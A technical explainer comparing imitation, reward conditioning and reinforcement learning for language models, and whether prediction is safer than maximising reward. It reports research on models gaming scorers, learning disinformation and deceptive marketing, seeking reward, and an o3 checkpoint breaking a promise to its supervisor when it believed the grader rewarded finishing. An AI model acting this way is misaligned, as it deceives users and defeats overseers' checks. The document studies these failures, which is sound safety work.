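Filtered imitation passes the filter's faults on to the model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people choosing between them. The model then trained on the winning message and the reasoning behind it. The table shows the percentage of messages about new items in which GPT-4o found each problem.

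| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 | 30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 6.97 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 3.97 | 7.78 | 6.64 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.69 | 0.98 | 1.24 |

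Nine of the ten rates rose, although the prompts included instructions to be truthful. Qwen's posts beat the original model's in 55.4% of contests, while Qwen's rate of disinformation more than doubled. The simulated readers saw only the messages, so inventing details carried no penalty for the model.

Some of these changes are tiny. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by about five pitches in 1,024, and its pitches sold no better than before. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. Populism rose again in both models, by 24.5% and 14.3% of its starting rate, and misrepresentation rose a little. But disinformation in posts and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell in both models.

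A variant that also taught the models to predict the audience's thoughts had a stronger effect on Qwen's posts. Disinformation nearly tripled with the first audience and rose by 77% with the second. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% gain in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from filtered imitation and the deception figure from this variant. With filtered imitation alone, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The experiment shows that a model can learn populism, and sometimes deception, by imitating its own most popular messages. El and Zou did not try GRPO, so their results don't show whether reinforcement learning would have done more damage.

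### Asking for a score

With perfect training, a language model asked for replies that go with some event O, such as a score of at least 0.8, follows the decision transformer's formula:

p(y | O) = p₀(y) · P(O | y) / P(O)

Here p₀ describes the replies in the training data. The best policy under a KL penalty was proportional to p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β), so the two are identical when

r(y) = β · log P(O | y)

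In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the reward for reply y, as the probability that the reply is acceptable. They show that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty approximates a Bayesian update of the original model on the evidence that its reply is acceptable. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the top-scoring reply, even if the reward were perfect. They conclude that the penalty is essential to the method and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for understanding it.

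In the example with three replies, the honest reply scored 0.7, the flattering one 0.8 and the one that exploits the scorer 1.0.

| Policy | Honest | Flattering | Fools the scorer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.79 |
| Asked for at least 0.8 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.81 |
| Asked for 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

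A request for at least 0.8 gives a slightly higher average score than the penalised policy, with less than a quarter as many exploits. But it also eliminates the honest reply. The flattering reply and the exploit keep their starting odds of 39 to 1, because the request does not distinguish between replies that meet it. A request for 1.0 produces the exploit every time, which is worse than the 54% exploit rate under reinforcement learning at β = 0.05.

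The effect of a modest request also grows when training is repeated. Suppose raters approve of the honest reply 70% of the time, the flattering one 80% and the exploit always. A model trained once on approved replies would produce the exploit 1.3% of the time. If each new round samples from the latest model, every round multiplies each reply's weight by P(O | y) again, so k rounds have the same effect as dividing β by k. After 20 rounds, the exploit's share reaches 67%. A loop such as Quark's therefore moves towards maximisation unless something like its KL penalty restrains it.

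Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reward conditioning minimises forward KL divergence from the target, as SFT does, whereas reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL and so tends to settle on a few good replies. In practice, training also stops before it reaches the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping early at the same KL divergence.

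A developer can even reach the target without training, by sampling replies from the original model until one qualifies. This takes an average of 2.5 attempts for a score of at least 0.8, and 100 for a score of 1.0.

The equivalence does not hold for agents in unpredictable environments. Conditioning a whole task on success changes the probabilities of outside events, not just of the agent's actions. Korbak describes the resulting agent as acting as if the best possible next state will always follow, however unlikely it is. Decision transformers failed for the same reason when they learned to gamble from recordings of lucky outcomes.

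### Copying a teacher

On-policy distillation minimises KL(p ‖ T), where p is the student's policy and T the teacher's. This is the same as maximising the average score, log(T(y)/p(y)), over the student's replies y. The score depends on the student's weights, but the extra gradient term this creates is the average of ∇log p(y), which is zero. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that training can therefore treat the score as a fixed reward and still follow the exact gradient.

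We can also measure the teacher against the student's starting model, p₀. Adding and subtracting log p₀ gives

KL(p ‖ T) = KL(p ‖ p₀) − average of log(T(y)/p₀(y))

so distillation is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β = 1 and the reward log(T(y)/p₀(y)). *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives this for each token and then multiplies the reward by a number λ. The best policy becomes proportional to

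p₀(y) · (T(y)/p₀(y))^λ

At λ = 1, this is the teacher. *D²-OPD* (2026) calls larger values extrapolation, because the student goes further in the direction from the starting model to the teacher.

Extrapolation exaggerates the teacher's faults as well as its strengths. Suppose the student gives the honest reply 60% of the time, the flattering one 39% and the exploit 1%, while the teacher gives them 80%, 17% and 3% of the time. At λ = 2, the student would give them 87%, 6% and 7% of the time. At λ = 3, it would give them 82%, 2% and 16% of the time. The exploit grows fastest because the teacher is three times as likely as the student to give it, but only a third more likely to give the honest reply.

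Common implementations of on-policy distillation simplify the objective. The version in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) holds the mix of partial replies fixed during each update, so the update ignores how each token affects the scores of later tokens. Full reinforcement learning on the whole reply would include that effect.

### When a learned judge helps

Developers often get better results from reinforcement learning than from imitation, which is puzzling if the two are so close. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training a reward model on preference judgements and then optimising a policy against it produces the same policy as fitting one directly to those judgements. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and networks that can represent the same set of rewards. Sampling new replies cannot add information about what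 people prefer, because a reward model trained on the old judgements scores them all.

Swamy and colleagues found that new samples helped in practice. They trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) in every case so that a difference in optimiser could not explain the result. One version learned from the original judgements. Another wrote 25 new summaries of each post, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same judgements, and learned from the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate stayed about 10 to 12 points higher as the amount of preference data varied.

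Swamy and colleagues think the reason is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from limited data, and training against it then narrows the search to policies that do well by a simple standard. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

The explanation predicts no advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments tested this. With two-word summaries, new samples raised the win rate by about one point at most. They did not help when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference to calculate that score, and a model that knew it could write it out. Both experiments also changed the task in other ways, so the explanation is plausible but not established. If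 it is right, a learned judge should help most with faults that are easy to recognise but hard to avoid.

### Combining the methods

Since the methods overlap so much, researchers have combined them. Lorenc and Neruda (2025), in *Utilizing Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning*, used evolution strategies to train a decision transformer with 825,098 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. Nine of ten runs succeeded, but the requested return had almost no effect on the return the trained models achieved. The median was between 8,354 and 8,447 points whether the request was −1,000, 0, 7,000 or 1,000,000.

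Evolution strategies (ES) rewarded high returns whatever return was requested, so training gave the models no incentive to use the request. Lorenc and Neruda suggest varying the requested return during training and rewarding returns close to it. A decision transformer's ability to follow a target evidently comes from its training rather than from the architecture alone.

Starting from an imitation-trained model did not help much either. At the usual noise level, ES erased what the transformer had learned from imitating a smaller network, and with less noise the model got worse before it improved. Lorenc and Neruda suspect that imitation had found weights that stop working when slightly altered. A follow-up, *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (Lorenc, 2025), found that rewarding new behaviour together with high returns worked about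 as well as rewarding returns alone. Rewarding only new behaviour was much slower.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba and colleagues tried to combine GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt with the wider coverage of ES. They divided the same total number of updates equally between the two methods. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Measure | GRPO | ES | GRPO, then ES | ES, then GRPO |
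|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pass@1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 46.6 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pass@32 | 77.0 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Pass@1 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Pass@32 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 79.2 |

Neither order of training with GRPO and ES reliably combines the strengths of both methods. GRPO followed by ES was a compromise between the two. ES followed by GRPO gave the DeepSeek model the best pass@32 and most of GRPO's pass@1, but it left the Llama model worse on both measures than GRPO alone did.

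Gan and Isola report a larger gain in *Iterative RandOpt* (2026). Their earlier method, RandOpt, ran all of its selected copies for each question. The new version trains a single model on the reasoning written by the best copies, adds noise to that model and repeats the process. After four rounds, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reached 92.9% on GSM8K, while ES levelled off just below 89% with the same amount of computation. Gan and Isola say that the new version also beat PPO and GRPO. These results cover one model and one benchmark, and much of RandOpt's gain on that benchmark had come from better formatting.

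Gan and Isola describe the training step as a policy gradient in which reasoning earns a reward of 1 if it came from a selected copy of the model and 0 otherwise. This is filtered imitation again, except that the filter selects whole copies, so poor reasoning can earn full reward if the copy that produced it did well overall.

### What stays different

Two methods with the same target can still differ in whether they ever find a good reply. GRPO and filtered imitation depend on the model's own samples, so they learn nothing from a good reply that is too rare to be sampled. ES might still find that reply by altering the weights, and a demonstration supplies it immediately.

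The methods also need different data. Reinforcement learning and ES need a scorer that can judge new replies throughout training, including unanticipated kinds of reply. Reward conditioning can work from scores assigned once, and imitation needs scores only if it filters the examples.

Reward conditioning also lets an operator change the target score after training. If requests for a score of 1.0 lead the model to exploit the reward, the operator can ask for 0.8 instead, provided the model has learned to follow such requests. Reinforcement learning at a fixed β builds the trade-off between reward and closeness to the reference model into the weights, so changing it usually means training again or filtering the model's replies.

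## Whether predicting is safer than maximising

A reward-conditioned model and a model trained by reinforcement learning can give the same replies during training but behave differently in situations that training did not cover. Some people who work on AI safety expect the reward-conditioned model to behave better there, because it learned to predict which replies go with a score rather than to maximise the score. The argument has four steps.

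1. A model trained on labelled recordings learns which behaviour goes with which outcome, and it has to predict bad outcomes as accurately as good ones.
2. The operator asks for a high score only when using the model.
3. Training therefore never rewards the model for wanting a high score.
4. A model that doesn't want a high score has no motive to cheat, deceive people or resist correction to get one.

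On an online forum, one proponent gave a roughly 45% chance that decision transformers are a much safer form of trial and error than reinforcement learning. They argued that a decision transformer has to imitate a player who scores 10 as faithfully as one who scores 100, so it can simulate an agent without being one. Reinforcement learning pushes the whole network towards the behaviour that scores 100, and the easiest way to produce that behaviour may be to become an agent whose goal is the score. One objection is that a simulated schemer can do as much damage as a real one, because its actions have the same effects.

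Marks (2022), in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, compares two ways of generating a picture of a cat. Searching for the image that a classifier rates most strongly as a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, whereas asking a model trained on captioned pictures for one captioned "cat" produces an ordinary cat. Marks hopes that agents built in the second way will get good scores by ordinary means.

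Human recordings also reflect values that the reward leaves out. If nobody in the recordings ever knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if the reward doesn't include a penalty for it. The model also doesn't have to break vases to learn that it shouldn't. Marks is not very confident in this reasoning, but thinks it plausible enough to test.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

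Step 3 is an advantage only if reinforcement learning teaches models to seek high scores. Reward hacking does not prove this. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that spun a boat in circles to collect points. The program hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for instance by solving a task honestly only because it expects the grader to catch cheating.

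*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever scores the model's output. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal this dependence when the grader rewards what the developers intended. Describing the grader's preferences in the prompt is also unreliable, because a capable model may recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

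The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning.

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader prefers one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these documents.
3. Fine-tune another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
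4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use each style.

If each copy tends to use the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preference over the opposing one. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. The opposing preference is needed because, in early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that EU law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law.

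Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Choices between the other authorities changed much less, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents does not fully explain the shift towards the grader. That shift was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

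A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents said that the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted opposite things. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
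|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader changed the odds of breaking the promise by a factor of about two for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. When both believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest. A safety test that gave models this impression would therefore have favoured the late checkpoint, even though its honesty depended more on being graded.

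This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but it comes from one family of models and mostly from coding. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning on checkable rewards and did not find the effect, so such training evidently does not always produce reward-seeking.

Exploitable rewards may make a model more likely to favour the grader. On one coding-style choice, the original gpt-oss-120b favoured the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to hack rewards did so by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the margin rose only from 2 points to 15.

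### Varied tasks and selection by score

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that, with the same total amount of training, more varied tasks favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates, split evenly across its tasks. If there are ten tasks, about 1,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works on only one of them. If there are 1,000 tasks, only about ten updates can. All 10,000 updates can reinforce a habit of working out what the grader checks, however many tasks there are.

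*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion earlier with a toy model. The model assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average, and that this skill carries over to new tasks at least as well as more direct skills. One reader objected that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favour other useful general skills as well, so the prediction is mainly that reward-seeking will beat narrow tricks. Whether reward-seeking beats a general habit of doing what the user asked depends on how often the grader rewards something else.

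The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to predict such changes. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a share π of replies gains weight in proportion to π times its average advantage. If it scores g standard deviations above the alternatives, its advantage is (1 − π)g and theirs is −πg. Its log-odds therefore rise in each batch by

2c · π(1 − π) · g

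where c is a constant of the training recipe. A behaviour found in half of all replies gains log-odds about 25 times as fast as one found in 1% of them. The habits that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves in a model therefore affect what reinforcement learning does next. The report found that the model after SFT did help predict its later behaviour, but that reinforcement learning could still change how common a behaviour was dramatically.

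The argument about varied tasks should also apply to evolution strategies (ES), since ES selects by score too. Suppose a trick adds 0.5 to the reward on one task in 100, while a habit of studying the grader adds 0.1 on every task. The trick raises an altered copy's average reward by 0.005 and the habit raises it by 0.1, so the update favours the habit 20 times as strongly. ES might discover a rare habit more slowly, but averaging over nearby weights would offer little protection against a habit this broad once it was established.

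Selection could also favour goals other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that could do as well as possible under selection. For example, a model might care about which version its developers keep, and seek reward only to influence that choice. Redwood Research thinks such models are far from certain to arise, partly because inoculation prompting could help well-intentioned models score almost as well.

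### Whether prediction avoids reward-seeking

Plain imitation doesn't select on a score, but its examples can still teach a model to seek reward. To check their test, Højmark and colleagues built models that tried to please a particular authority, using only supervised fine-tuning. For one of them, they told gpt-oss-120b to act on the grader's behalf, kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning to make pleasing the grader look like its own goal, and trained the model on the results. On short programming tasks, the resulting model favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points. A developer could accidentally do something similar by training a model on the reasoning of one that already seeks reward.

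To predict which replies score 9, a reward-conditioned model has to learn what earns a high score. If it then learns that the scorer has begun to give higher scores to a certain coding style, an accurate model should adopt that style when asked for a 9. It would therefore count as a reward-seeker under Højmark's definition, even though its training never rewarded high scores over low ones.

The operator can change or remove the label, which may be an advantage. Researchers could test this by applying the contrastive method to a reward-conditioned model with a high label, a middling label and no label. If the preference for the grader disappeared without the high label, step 3 would describe a real difference from reinforcement learning. If the preference persisted, keeping the high label out of training would not have prevented the model from adopting the grader's preferences as a general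 guide.

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, is another way to check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to hack. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Similar work on decision transformers is much less advanced. One researcher examined small game-playing models by varying the requested return and observing how their actions changed. An earlier model had seemed to keep improving when asked for returns above those in its data, but the researcher suspected this was a coincidence, since a function fitted to the recorded returns may happen to give sensible actions a little beyond them without the model having any internal goal of scoring more. We can learn little from such small models about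 whether a large one would develop goals.

### How much to ask for

Even a predictor with no goals of its own can produce an exploit when someone asks for a high enough score. Critics of the safety argument say the danger comes from the highest-scoring policies, whichever method finds them. In the example with three replies, asking for a perfect score selected only the exploit.

The usual answer is to request a less extreme score. Conditioning on an outcome O gives a reply y the probability p₀(y)·P(O | y)/P(O). Because P(O | y) cannot exceed one, requesting O makes a reply at most 1/P(O) times as likely as it was in the data. For a score in the top 5%, the limit is 20, so an exploit used in one of every 100,000 recorded replies would appear in at most one of every 5,000 replies. Reinforcement learning with a fixed KL penalty has no such cap, because the factor by which it multiplies a reply's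 probability keeps growing with the reply's score.

Marks describes three ways to set the target.

- **A fixed score.** The operator picks a score that would be good enough and keeps asking for it.
- **A percentile.** The operator asks for a score near the top of those seen so far, such as the 95th percentile. Marks likes this option best.
- **A random score weighted towards high ones.** The program draws each target with a probability proportional to how common the score is, multiplied by the exponential of the score. This gives the same policy as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so Marks is more nervous about it.

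How the operator sets the target can therefore matter more than whether training used prediction. The length of the task matters too. If an agent chooses each of ten actions from the top 5% of human actions at that point, the whole sequence can be up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, times as likely as it was in the human data. Every step may look normal even though no person would have carried out the plan. Applying the 5% target to the whole task limits this increase to a factor of 20, but brings back the decision transformer's difficulties with luck and missing returns.

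The limit also assumes that the model predicts accurately. If nobody goes near the vase in the human recordings, they give little guidance to a model that has bumped into it. Marks accepts that unfamiliar inputs could produce unfamiliar behaviour, but points out that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 still gave fairly normal outputs when prompted with nonsense. That is weak evidence about agents, because a normal-looking action can still be harmful in the wrong situation.

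### When the model learns from its own attempts

A model that only imitates recordings will struggle to do much better than the best people in them. Marks therefore proposes letting the model act, adding its attempts to the data and retraining it, as the online decision transformer does. This brings back selection by score, though perhaps more gradually than reinforcement learning would.

Suppose the data consists of 10,000 attempts, including one hack with the highest score, and the operator asks for scores in the top 5%. That range contains 500 attempts, so a model that imitates them perfectly will hack 0.2% of the time. If its next 10,000 attempts replace the old ones, they will include 20 hacks, all in the new top 500. The table shows how this process continues, and how it changes if half of the data always comes from people who never hack. Marks suggests such a mixture as one way to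 keep the model from drifting too far.

| Round of retraining | Hacks when all new data comes from the model | Hacks when half the data stays human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Keeping human data slows the takeover only slightly, because asking for the top 5% excludes most of that data. The takeover would usually be slower in real training, which replaces the data more gradually and fits it less exactly. An operator who asked for exactly the 95th-percentile score would avoid copying a rare hack that scored much higher, but not one that scored close to the 95th percentile.

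Marks hopes that people will notice bad behaviour while it is still uncommon. If 4% of attempts were hacks, someone who read 75 attempts would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one hack. They would still have to recognise it, which may be hard if the hack works by deceiving the people who assign the scores.

Some critics doubt that the change would be gradual. A capable model might learn from a single example that hacking scores far higher, and switch at once. The reply is that retraining still fits the model to all the data, including the 499 honest attempts among the top 500. This is convincing when the operator's request covers the whole top 5%, but not when it specifies the record score, because the only example of that score is a hack. Marks proposed testing how suddenly such agents adopt exploits, for instance with a known trick that gives unlimited points in the Atari game Qbert.

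### Predicting dangerous authors

The most accurate prediction may also require a model to imitate something dangerous. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats this as a central risk. Suppose an operator asks for a research paper better than almost anything people write. The model might predict that 1% of papers come from advanced AI systems, and that one in ten of those papers meets this standard, compared with one in 10,000 papers by humans. By Bayes' rule, a paper that good has a 91% chance of coming from an AI. If the model also predicts that such systems are deceptive, it may write a deceptive paper.

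The operator can make the model more likely to predict human writing by asking for a paper by a named human expert, or by describing a world without advanced AI. Keeping the request modest also helps, because a human is then the more likely author. These methods work only if the model predicts text as though the description were true, and the description becomes less plausible as the requested work gets further beyond what people can do.

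Predictions can also affect what they predict. Suppose someone asks a model whether the next card they lay down will be a heart, and promises to lay down the queen of hearts if it answers "yes" and a random card if it answers "no". "No" would be right 75% of the time, but "yes" would always be right. Ordinary SFT does not reward a model for influencing events in this way, because the recorded answers are already fixed. Retraining a model on the outcomes of its own answers can reward it, because "yes" would turn out to be correct more often than "no".

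### Relying on human demonstrators

A model that imitates people also learns their faults, including flattery, carelessness and deceit. Developers can choose better demonstrators or filter the examples, but research on emergent misalignment showed that training on a narrow set of bad examples can affect behaviour on subjects far from those examples. A predictor trained on human text is therefore only as safe as the people it imitates and its predictions of what they would do next.

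In 2021, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proposed an imitator that asks its demonstrator for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of credible hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Imitator |
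|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the files | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Leave them alone | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Delete them | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator | – | – | 30% |

As long as a correct hypothesis remains in the set, the imitator never takes an action on its own initiative more often than the demonstrator would. A false hypothesis that recommends something terrible can make the imitator ask more questions but cannot make it take that action. Cohen and colleagues prove that events that are very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts, and that the imitator asks questions less often over time.

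This is a much stronger guarantee than ordinary imitation offers, but it applies to an idealised learner. A language model does not keep an explicit list of hypotheses, and several networks trained on similar data might all make the same mistake. The guarantee also requires a demonstrator who is available to answer and knows what to do.

That last condition limits every method based on demonstrations. Marks thinks people could demonstrate a safe, if unskilled, way to tend a kitchen or run a company, but is less sure about managing a smart power grid. Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs only people who can judge the results, which is often easier. A developer who wants an imitator to exceed its demonstrators can ask it for scores that are rare in the demonstrations or retrain it on its own best attempts. Both methods bring back some of the pressure towards high scores that prediction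 was meant to avoid.
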